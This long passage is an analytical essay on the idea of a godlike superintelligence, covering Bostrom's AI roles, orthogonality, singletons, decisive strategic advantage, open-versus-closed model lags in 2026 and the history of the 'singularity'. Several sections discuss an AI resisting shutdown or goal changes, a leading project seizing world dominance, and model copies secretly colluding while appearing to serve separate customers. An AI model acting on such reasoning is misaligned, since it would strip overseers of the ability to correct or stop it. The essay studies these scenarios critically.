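Bostrom began his answer to the 2009 Edge question, "What will change everything?", with the second premise. He wrote that people have neither special strength nor unusually sharp teeth, so their brains must explain their dominant position. The third premise comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who marked a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein on a line. People usually imagine the last two far apart. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) restates Yudkowsky's reasons for putting them at almost the same point, which are that an average person hardly differs from Einstein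 in number of neurons, brain structure or the amount of evolution required, while a mouse differs immensely from a chimpanzee. The fourth premise rests mainly on engineering. A skull has to fit through a birth canal and a brain runs on about 20 watts, but a data centre has neither restriction.

The third premise also explains why the cleverest people don't hold most of the power, even if intelligence gives power. If all humans are nearly equal in intelligence on the larger scale, wealth, charm or luck could easily outweigh the small differences among them. Luck does not explain humans' power over chimpanzees, because the gap in intelligence is much larger.

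The history of AI gives mixed support to the idea of a narrow band. Chess programs took about thirty years to get from the level of a competent amateur to beating the world champion in 1997, so if the band is narrow, they crossed it slowly. Language models, by contrast, went from unreliable school arithmetic to helping with open problems in mathematics in roughly four years. Defenders of the narrow band add that even several years is short compared with the seventy or more that researchers have spent on AI. However, each example measures only one skill. The models that crossed the human range in mathematics haven't yet crossed it in housework, so the width of the band depends on the task.

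A more serious objection is that human power comes mostly from accumulated culture. People with brains much like ours lived about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. A modern engineer alone in a forest would struggle to make a steel knife, because the engineer's power depends on mines, schools, suppliers and thousands of years of other people's discoveries. On this view, a machine slightly cleverer than humans would be one more clever contributor to a very large shared effort.

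Supporters reply that culture itself needed a certain kind of brain. Chimpanzees learn from each other, but they don't build on what they learn from one generation to the next, and a modest change in the brain seems to have made that possible in humans. Supporters also reply that a machine wouldn't have to start from nothing, because language models have already learned from a large part of what people have written. If one copy discovered something, its owner could give the discovery to every other copy within minutes, while a human student needs years to learn what a teacher already knows.

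If the decisive step was the ability to accumulate knowledge, as the first reply holds, then humans have already taken it, which is an unwelcome conclusion for that reply's supporters. A machine could accumulate knowledge faster, but that would not necessarily create a gap like the one between people and chimpanzees, who can't take part in the process at all. The disagreement is therefore about whether there is another step of that kind above the human level, and nobody has a theory of intelligence good enough to settle it.

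A second objection is that natural selection favoured apes that survived and had offspring, and for most of their history a talent for engineering would have helped little with either. When selection did begin to favour social learning and toolmaking, a large improvement was therefore easy to make. AI companies, however, have tried to make useful systems from the beginning. They may have made such easy improvements along the way, so they won't necessarily see a sudden leap in power.

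One reply is that developers don't train directly for the ability to run a company or invent a technology either. They train models to predict text, please human raters and pass tests, and an important ability could appear as a side effect, much as science did in humans. Another is that if evolution, which wasn't selecting for technology, got from chimpanzees to nuclear reactors with such a small change to the brain, engineers who do aim for technology might get much further. Both sides can draw on the same facts, which suggests that one case of evolution can't settle the matter.

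The argument makes it reasonable to think that a mind could greatly exceed ours, and hard to be confident that humans are at the top of the scale. It doesn't show that a mind only slightly more capable than ours would be far more powerful. The ape case is a single jump between two species, and extrapolating from it assumes that power keeps rising as steeply above the human level as it did below. The step from a very capable human to a somewhat more capable machine might bring another industrial revolution, or only a modest improvement in existing professional services.

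### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

How powerful a superintelligence would be in practice also depends on the job people give it. Bostrom distinguishes four roles, which *Superintelligence 15*, another part of the reading guide, summarises. Take a system intended to help against malaria:

- An oracle only answers questions. Asked how to end malaria, it would describe a vaccine.
- A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. It would manufacture the vaccine, deliver it and stop.
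- A sovereign acts by itself in pursuit of goals that may take decades. It would choose its own methods and keep working against malaria without further orders.
- A tool has no goals of its own. A scientist would run it to screen molecules, as scientists run other software now.

By this classification, most AI agents of 2026 are genies, because they carry out long tasks and then wait for instructions. The reading guide points out that even an AI working quietly in an office would be a sovereign if nobody directed it.

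An oracle may be less safe than it seems. Yudkowsky objected that a system can't answer very hard questions without deciding what to learn and how to search, so it must already pursue goals in its thinking. Bostrom worries that someone could misuse an oracle even if it worked perfectly. The roles can also more or less imitate each other. A person who carries out every plan that an oracle proposes has given it much of the power of a sovereign, only more slowly. The choice of role therefore changes how easily people can intervene, but it doesn't firmly limit what the system could achieve.

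The popular God machine is a quality superintelligence, usually a very fast one, in the role of a sovereign. It has ideas no human could have and acts on them without asking permission. Ian Hogarth's "God-like AI", which develops autonomously and transforms the world, fits this description well. Altman's "magic intelligence in the sky", which supplies services through products such as ChatGPT, is closer to a genie. People also usually imagine only one such machine. That would require what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, but a superintelligence could exist without one.

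### What a superintelligence could not know

Traditional theology describes God as omniscient, omnipotent and perfectly good. A superintelligence only has to greatly exceed human intelligence, so it could fall infinitely short of omniscience and omnipotence.

Chaos sets one limit to its knowledge. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, which is roughly right for large weather systems. If the error is e₀ today, it will be

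e₀ × 2^(t/2)

after t days. Now give the forecaster instruments that are a thousand times better. Since 1,000 is about 2¹⁰, it takes ten doublings for the error to grow back to its old size, and ten doublings take twenty days. The thousandfold improvement has therefore bought about twenty more days of useful forecast. A millionfold improvement would buy about forty. To gain a whole year, the forecaster would need measurements about 10⁵⁵ times better, and long before that would be trying to track distances far smaller than an atom. In the real atmosphere the gain is smaller still, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms.

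More intelligence helps very little with this. A better mind could make better use of the measurements, but it can't recover information that nobody collected. The same should apply to parts of human affairs where small accidents, such as meeting a future business partner on a train, have large effects.

But chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. A machine that can't forecast next year's storms could still design roofs that withstand all of them. A casino can't predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, yet it makes money every year because it knows the averages and sets the rules. A superintelligence could similarly influence events without foreseeing them in detail.

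A second limit is that some problems take too many steps. A common form of encryption uses a 256-bit secret key, which has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible values. A computer that had tried 10³⁰ keys a second since the beginning of the universe, a speed far beyond any existing machine, would have tried about 4 × 10⁴⁷ keys, less than one part in 10²⁹ of the total. A superintelligence would have to find a flaw in the cipher or, more likely, persuade somebody to hand over the key.

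Some problems provably have no general shortcut. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that for chess on larger and larger boards, the number of steps needed to work out who wins with perfect play grows faster than any fixed power of the board's size. No amount of intelligence can get around this limit. But it gives people little protection, because programs can beat them without playing perfectly, as they have in ordinary chess for about twenty years.

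### What it could not do

No machine can be omnipotent, because every machine needs matter and energy. Making a kilogram of aluminium currently takes about 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and the chemistry of the usual process requires at least about 6. An engineer of any intelligence using that process could therefore cut the electricity needed by only a little more than half.

The speed of light also restricts very large minds. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth's surface, and in that time a 2-gigahertz processor completes about 130 million cycles. The parts of a system spread over several continents would have to do most of their computing without exchanging information, so the system would behave more like Bostrom's collective superintelligence than a single mind.

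These limits still allow an agent to be far more powerful than humanity. The Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, while humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power in total. An agent that learned to use even 1% of that sunlight would have about 85 times as much power as humanity uses today, without breaking any law of physics. So the limits mean a superintelligence could not literally be a god, but they don't show that it would be manageable. Whether factories, laws and experiments would slow it down in practice is a separate question.

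### Intelligence without benevolence

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a superintelligent mind would not necessarily be good. Goodness is the third divine attribute, and the one people most often assume without argument, because they suppose a mind so much wiser than ours would surely be good. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He pictures intelligence and goals as the orthogonal (perpendicular) axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible mind. One such mind might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another might want as many paperclips as possible.

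The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. An agent with that skill can count sand very efficiently, and the skill does not make it care about anything better. To show how different a mind could be from ours, Bostrom compares the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the slapstick comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but their brains would look almost the same, and both minds belong to a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds.

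Bostrom gives several reasons why even a very intelligent machine might not become good simply by learning enough. Some philosophers believe that there are moral truths, and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. But according to David Hume, beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Even if Hume was wrong, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might also be brilliant at planning but lack whatever faculty people need to grasp moral truths. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still plan his other days perfectly.

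The orthogonality thesis has exceptions, but they do little to weaken it. A very simple system may not be able to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long. As a claim about which minds are possible, the thesis is very plausible, unless a good planner must come to understand morality and cannot resist acting on that understanding. Defenders of that view have to establish both claims.

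The thesis is a much weaker guide to which minds people will build. In 2012, Bostrom expected that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Language models don't fit that expectation neatly, because developers don't write a goal into them. The models learn from vast amounts of human writing and then from further training, and they can discuss human values in detail. Their goals are not picked at random from all the goals Bostrom considered possible. But a model can describe a value well without holding it as a final goal, so fluent moral conversation is weak evidence of good will.

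A machine with strange goals could still be dangerous. In the same paper, Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, which he calls instrumental convergence. A machine that counts grains of sand can't finish if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to keep itself running. It also has a reason to stop people from giving it a new goal, because it would then stop counting. The strength of this tendency depends on how far ahead a system plans and whether it has lasting goals. A tool that answers one query and shuts down has little reason to resist being switched off or given a new goal.

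### A God Machine that polices intentions

The philosophers' God Machine has almost the opposite design, with a benevolent purpose and great power over people but no need for general superintelligence. Savulescu and Persson introduced it in *Moral enhancement, freedom and the God Machine* (2012) as a thought experiment about whether preventing people from doing wrong would take away their freedom.

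*Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes the God Machine as a hypothetical computer that monitors every person's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. When somebody is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, or has just decided to, the machine makes that person change their mind or forget the idea. It does not prevent lesser wrongs such as petty theft and tax evasion. Persson and Savulescu regard any interference with freedom as bad in itself, so they allow it only to prevent something worse. They don't expect anyone to build the machine in the foreseeable future, if ever.

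Persson and Savulescu begin their defence with people who never consider murder. The machine never intervenes in their decisions, so they act for the same reasons as they would without it. Persson and Savulescu compare such a person with someone who happily stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked, and who, they argue, stays freely. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that people can be responsible for what they do even if they couldn't have done otherwise.

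Persson and Savulescu defend the machine differently in the case of would-be murderers. The law already forbids murder, and the machine would make it impossible. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes them as saying that any loss of freedom would be outweighed because "there are no victims suffering from serious crimes". They also ask why billions of people are comfortable with a God who sees every thought and yet permits the torture of children, but are horrified by a machine that would prevent it.

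The bioethicist John Harris does find it horrifying. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) argues that people can lose a freedom without ever trying to use it. If officials secretly cancel your passport, and you never travel or find out, you were still wrong to think you could leave, and Harris says it would be odd to claim that no harm had been done. He gives a similar case of seriously ill people who keep a lethal dose of painkillers as a last resort. If the machine replaced the painkillers with sugar, these people would have lost control over their deaths even if they never took the pills.

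The examples show that an unused option can be worth having. They are less effective against the machine's actual restrictions, because a decent person might want to travel abroad or choose how to die, but wouldn't want to torture someone. Pugh (2017) makes the related point in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that defenders of the "freedom to fall" still have to explain why it matters more than people behaving morally.

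A better objection concerns who holds the power. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, compares people under the machine to slaves with a kindly master. Even if the master never gives an order, the slaves aren't free, because he could interfere whenever he liked. Likewise, equipment that can erase a murderous intention could erase any other. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine's list of forbidden acts, but they would also have the machine intervene if members were about to decide to remove murder from the list. The machine would then be altering the minds of its own supervisors, which makes Sparrow's comparison look quite fair.

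Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, questions whether the God Machine is intelligible, given how philosophers usually understand beliefs, desires and intentions. As a rough illustration, suppose a man wants his rival dead more than he wants anything else, and believes he can safely poison him this evening. On a common view, his intention to do so follows from that desire and that belief. If the machine removes only the intention, he still has every reason to form it again a second later. If it also removes the desire or the belief, it changes much more of his mind than the modest description suggests. Persson and Savulescu do allow the machine to make people forget, which may answer the charge of incoherence, but only by making the interference larger.

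Young adds that nobody in such a world could tell whether someone who refrained from murder deserved credit. Everyone would know the machine would step in, so even a threatened victim might have no more reason for fear than someone watching a horror film.

The God Machine has a godlike role because it watches every mind and can overrule any of them, but it wouldn't need a godlike intellect to do this. Harris thinks that it would have to reason for itself, and that it might conclude that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation and then engineer children without either. It would need some judgment, for example to distinguish murder from self-defence, but judges and juries do this with ordinary human intelligence, and the machine could do it without knowing anything about physics or poetry.

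Conversely, an oracle could surpass every living scientist and still control nobody, if it were kept in a sealed room and answered one question a week. The God Machine's power comes mainly from its connection to everyone's brain, and a much less intelligent machine with the same connection would be just as hard to disobey.

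## One dominant system or many

The third claim is that the machine will have no rival of similar strength. Without equals, a superintelligence could do more or less as it liked instead of having to bargain with them. Those who expect a single machine usually argue that the first developer to reach a certain level would pull so far ahead that nobody else could catch up.

### Singletons and decisive advantages

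In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom adds that a singleton could contain many kinds of agents with different goals, as a democratic state does.

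A singleton could therefore include many machines, such as ten thousand different AI systems run by a world government. A very successful machine also might not be a singleton. Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7*, another part of the reading guide to Bostrom's book, that copies of an AI could together be worth more than all human labour while different people controlled them. Control of new technologies is usually spread among many people like this.

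A project has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other strengths would let it dominate the world. This is a demanding standard. Readers of the guide disagreed about whether the United States met it even from 1945 to 1949, when it had the only atomic bombs. One thought that the country could have dominated the world by immediately attacking Soviet cities and quickly making more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to the Germans, so the loss of a few cities would not have crippled it.

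The United States didn't try, and human groups with a decisive advantage might often hold back. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely to use such an advantage. A government would probably refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction, but a machine that was indifferent to risk might accept it.

Bostrom's argument for a single winner starts from historical cases, in which the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. If AI took decades to get from human level to superintelligence, a lead that short would hardly matter, because the rivals would pass through each stage almost together. If it took a week, the leader would probably finish before anyone else began. If progress were accelerating, even a rival that had already begun would be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence. The winner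 could then use its technology to stop others from catching up.

### What a six-month lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how capability grows. Suppose two developers follow the same path, with the second always six months behind. If capability grows exponentially at a constant rate, the leader is always ahead by the factor that capability grows in six months. Faster growth makes the lead more valuable, since this ratio is about 1.4 to 1 if capability doubles every year and 4 to 1 if it doubles every three months.

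Now suppose that capability grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is the date at which the formula would give infinity. The follower's capability is 1/(T − t + 0.5), so the leader's advantage is

(T − t + 0.5) / (T − t) = 1 + 0.5/(T − t)

| Time left before T | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Half a year | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| A tenth of a year (about five weeks) | 10 | 1.67 | 6 to 1 |
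| A hundredth of a year (under four days) | 100 | 1.96 | 51 to 1 |

The follower is still exactly six months behind on the calendar, but almost all of the leader's progress has happened within those six months.

Capability can't actually become infinite, so this growth has to stop somewhere. If the ceiling is 100, the leader reaches it just before T, and the follower catches up half a year later. Five months after reaching the ceiling, the leader would still be about nine times as capable. The leader therefore has only a few months of overwhelming superiority, unless it uses them to hold the follower back.

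It's also unclear how much power a 51-fold advantage would give. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's guide, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this conceivable but unlikely. If everyone else had the follower's technology, the leader in the example would reach a ratio of 10,000 only about 26 minutes before T. A company spending a hundred times as much would need a far smaller increase, so Christiano's estimate is less reassuring about large developers.

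One reader objected that a project wouldn't have to outproduce everyone else, since it could concentrate on overpowering armies or steal what others made. Christiano answered that a dominant firm was more likely to have its own assets confiscated. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

### Secrets, leaks and sales

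The example assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If leaks or departing staff cut the follower's lag from six months to one month, the leader's advantage five weeks before T is less than 2 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. Selling the technology can also reduce the leader's advantage. Christiano expects a small group with a new technology to sell or lease it, because it is worth more when more people use it, and he expects the much larger outside world to then overtake the group.

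Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could win even without a sudden jump. He imagined AI progress as an industrial revolution that ran 10 to 100 times faster than the first. He reasoned that a 30-year technological lead was plausibly decisive during the original, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years, which is fairly common, might be decisive this time.

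Within a few months he realised that part of this argument was wrong, and he later explained the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 120 secret ideas and its rival discovers 40 a year, the company is three years ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rival discovers 400 a year, and the same 120 ideas keep the company ahead for less than four months.

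Kokotajlo compared the rivals to two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This assumes that each project makes all its own discoveries and keeps them secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it's as though a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks. Kokotajlo therefore concluded that a gradual and widely shared acceleration makes a single winner less likely. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start would probably have enough of a lead. He added that such a company wouldn't need to fight a government, since it might gain control of one through lobbying and activism.

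This correction may go too far. A reader asked whether a decisive advantage depends on how many ideas the leader is ahead by, rather than how many months, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. In the 1/(T − t) example, the lead in months never grows, but the leader ends up 51 times as capable as the follower. The number of months matters less than what the follower can discover, copy or buy during them.

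### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In December 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether a single AI's improvements would stay within that system. Yudkowsky, in *Hard Takeoff*, expected a sudden acceleration once an AI understood AI theory as well as human researchers do. In his next post he argued that the gains would mostly stay inside one system because minds cannot easily exchange what they learn. Two programs that each saw an apple for the first time would form separate concepts of it, and whatever they then learned about apples would in effect be in different languages. Sharing that knowledge would be hard even if they ran the same source code, and much harder if their designs differed. An AI could therefore improve its own code far more easily than it could sell the improvement to another AI.

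Yudkowsky also doubted that a population of specialized machines could do everything a human can without any one of them being able to do so alone. A machine that could do only biology research would be like an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs, because biology research uses abilities that are also useful in many other jobs.

Yudkowsky summarized Hanson as expecting many AI systems to trade knowledge and skills, though he warned that his summary might be unfair. In this account, the machines, their owners and the surrounding economy would all speed up together, as the modern economy does but with a shorter doubling time. Hanson replied that most new technologies begin in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and pneumatic tubes for mail, and then converge on a standard. He said academic AI systems were incompatible because researchers cared more about papers than products,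 and he expected commercial developers to try much harder to share. He thought developers who started from scratch would rarely beat groups that had been pooling their improvements for years.

Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. He thought a machine would need an enormous amount of accumulated content. AI Impacts, a research group, reports his later view that intelligence depends on many tools that are not fully general, and that it advances through lots of small improvements.

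Yudkowsky and Hanson were each partly right. Single models now do both biology and programming, as Yudkowsky's comparison with toasters would suggest. Language models also learn mostly by predicting raw text, which seems to count against Hanson's "pure fantasy" remark, although that text contains much of the accumulated content he said a machine would need. Hanson was right that commercial designs would converge. The language barrier is also much lower than Yudkowsky expected, because models from different companies can exchange findings in English or code. Part of the barrier remains, since nobody can simply copy a skill from one model into another of a different design. It is still unsettled whether one system would pull far ahead of the others once AI did most of the work of improving AI, which was the main question between them.

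### Services and networks of agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, published a proposal called Comprehensive AI Services in 2019. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the view that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services, each with a limited task, than from one agent. One service might design a circuit and another test it, and each would stop when it finished its task.

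Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents that each lack it, which they call patchwork AGI. In their example, a coordinating agent is asked for a report on a company's finances. It has a second agent search for news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth write and run code that analyses the trends. The coordinator then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone. In this view, AGI is a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents. It might have no clear date of arrival, though a much better coordinator could also bring it about suddenly.

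Tomašev and colleagues argue on economic grounds that a single model able to do everything would be too expensive for most jobs. Customers would choose something cheaper and good enough, so many specialist systems would survive. They also allow for people in the network, as long as the machines set the goals and give the humans only narrow tasks. A sceptic could reasonably say that this makes patchwork AGI too easy to achieve, since the people might be supplying the abilities that the machines lack.

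The technical case for a patchwork of AI systems has weakened since it was made. At that time, most models could not complete software tasks that took a person longer than three hours. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report from Firefox developer Mozilla, says the best closed models can now complete tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, so fewer jobs need a team of agents with different skills. The economic case has held up better. Mozilla also found that the best open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, was three points behind the leader on a general index and cost 60% as much.

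A network of many agents may also have a single owner. If one company runs the coordinator and can replace any of the other agents, the network is one competitor.

### The gaps between rivals in late 2026

At the end of 2026, no developer leads on every task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on Epoch AI's index of general capability, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the GDPx benchmark and did best at controlling a humanoid robot. This split is not what one would expect if a single system had pulled well ahead of the others.

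Developers of open-weight models are some months behind those of closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Amazon Ergo, the best American one, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Several other major open-weight models since 2024 were also about two to six months behind at release, with no clear trend.

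Other measures give different lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer one in computer security skills. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be more accurate.

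Mozilla's estimates give real figures for the exponential example. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models should therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. That lead is useful for a business but far too small for world domination. Mozilla also estimates that open models double their task length every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though short trends like these often don't last.

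None of this rules out a future breakaway. A steady lag in months is consistent with both versions of the worked example, including the one in which the leader becomes 51 times as capable. The leading labs also have stronger unreleased models, and Raschka notes that these labs may have reached the published scores earlier in private. Open weights let rivals use a finished model but don't give them the method for making the next one. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. So rivals can copy a released model quickly, but a lab that kept its best model and its methods secret during a rapid acceleration could build a larger lead than any public index would show.

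### When are thousands of copies one system?

Even if one developer did win, it would probably run its model as many copies. Suppose 5,000 copies of one model are at work. Whether they amount to one system depends on three things:

- Shared weights: the copies have the same learned parameters, so they start with the same skills and tendencies.
- Shared goals: they are working towards the same result, and a copy will give up its own part of the job if that helps the whole.
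- Shared control: one person, organisation or program can redirect or stop all of them.

| Case | Weights | Goals | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 copies write software for one company | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| 5,000 copies each serve a different customer | Shared | Separate | Partly shared |
| Different models divide up one company's project | Different | Shared | Shared |
| Rival companies' agents trade in a market | Different | Separate | Separate |

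The copies writing software are one system by all three criteria, but not quite one mind. Each has read different files and made different discoveries, so they have to write notes to each other. Tomašev and colleagues point out that such teams can still coordinate better than people, because one agent can deal directly with every member and the team needs few layers of management. The agents trading in a market, by contrast, are many systems by all three criteria.

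The claim that one machine will stand alone is about how many independent powers there are, so systems should be counted mainly by who controls them. Different models working on one company's project count as one system, just as a firm is one competitor although its employees have different brains. Copies of the same model serving different customers count as many, because two of them could be trying to win the same lawsuit for opposite sides. But the developer can usually retrain or withdraw the model for everybody at once, which no customer can do. If it used that power to direct all the copies towards one purpose, they would very quickly become a single system.

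Shared weights matter more for safety. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error 10% of the time. Three independent reviewers would all miss it 0.1% of the time, but three copies with exactly the same blind spot would all miss it 10% of the time. By this standard, the 5,000 copies with different customers are much closer to one system than to 5,000.

Goals are the hardest of the three to check, because a copy may pursue a different goal from the one its user assigns. If copies serving separate customers all came to want the same outcome and secretly worked together to bring it about, each would still appear to be working for its own customer. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes agents united only by common values, so these copies would be a singleton if they were powerful enough to overrule everyone else, even with nobody directing them.

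## The meanings of "singularity"

The fourth claim is that the machine will arrive through a sharp turn, usually called "the singularity". The word has at least four meanings: the creation of a mind greater than any human's, a limit to what people can predict, a runaway loop of self-improvement, and a long period of accelerating change. These could happen decades apart, and the last could happen without any of the others. In 2026 several leaders of AI companies announced that the singularity had begun or was close, but most did not define it.

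### Von Neumann and Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. The earliest known use of the word for human history is in an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Beyond that point, human affairs could not continue as people knew them. In the quoted sentence, Ulam doesn't make clear which of them chose the word, and he doesn't mention thinking machines. In this sense, any sufficiently disruptive technology could bring about a singularity.

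Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, tied the word to superhuman intelligence. In a 1983 magazine article, he compared the arrival of such an intelligence to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if such an intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030.

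Vinge expected a break with the past because of speed. Animals often adapt to new problems only as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can imagine the result of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A greater intelligence would run these mental simulations even faster, and might soon design a mind greater than itself. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because their most careful extrapolations kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

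AI was one of Vinge's four routes to this event. Large computer networks might also "wake up" together with their users, people might become superhuman through very close links with computers, or biologists might improve the brain. Vinge thought it would probably be easier to amplify human intelligence than to build a mind from scratch. But he considered superhuman intelligence of some kind essential. Without it, he wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

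Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons were far more powerful than most researchers believed, computers would remain much weaker than brains. Hardware would then stop improving in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of such complicated machines. Something a little like this happened in about 2005, when the clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising quickly, mainly because of heat. But engineers made more processors work side by side, and total computing power kept growing.

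### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word famous with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected AI to reach human level by 2029, but the singularity to come only in 2045. By then, he predicted, people would be merging with their machines through brain implants and microscopic robots, and the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

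Kurzweil based these dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. People use each generation of technology to build the next one faster, and success attracts money, which also speeds up the work. Any one technology eventually reaches its limits, but engineers then look for a replacement, as they did when they moved from vacuum tubes to transistors. Kurzweil concluded that computing power would keep growing exponentially through one technology after another. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second and used that figure to work out when a computer of a given price would match it. He expected brain scanners to improve at a similar rate and show programmers how to write the software.

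Kurzweil claimed that, under this law, the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. The first decade of this century would then bring as much progress as 20 years at the 2000 rate, the second as much as 40 and the tenth as much as 10,240. The ten decades add up to 20,460 years, which fits his claim that the century would bring about 20,000 years of progress. But nobody can check whether the rate doubled between 2000 and 2010, because progress has no unit of measurement.

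Kurzweil supported the claim with charts of major events, from the first living cells to the personal computer, in which the gaps between events shrink steadily towards the present. Critics objected that the pattern depends on which events are included. Suppose a historian picks one event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps of 9,000, 900 and 90 years look like rapid acceleration, but they result from the historian's choice of dates. A historian in 1500 who followed the same rule would have found history accelerating towards 1500. Kurzweil answered by combining fifteen lists compiled by other people, and the pattern remained. He therefore didn't create it by picking the events himself, but the lists may share a bias, because everyone who compiles one knows more about recent events than about ancient ones.

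The physicist Theodore Modis objected that real growth follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. Kurzweil agrees that this is true of single technologies, so they disagree about whether a successor will always arrive in time to continue the growth. Successors have repeatedly done so in computing, but not in air travel. Airliners went from about 150 kilometres an hour in the 1920s to about 900 in the late 1950s, and they still fly at roughly that speed. The law of accelerating returns therefore describes the history of computing quite well, but it can't guarantee that another successor will arrive.

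Even unlimited computing power would not automatically produce intelligence. The neuroscientist David Linden accused Kurzweil of confusing biological data with biological insight. Linden pointed out that the cost of sequencing a genome had fallen exponentially while understanding of genetics had grown very slowly, and he expected brain research to follow the same pattern.

### The forecasts so far

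Linden was right about the brain. Kurzweil expected scanning to contribute to an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and it hasn't. In 2024 researchers finished mapping the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts did better. He expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected $1,000 to buy that much power by around 2020. A graphics card that Nvidia launched at $999 in January 2025 could do about 5.6 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ at very low precision. Five years after the forecast date, the card was between 6 and 180 times too slow, depending on the precision used.

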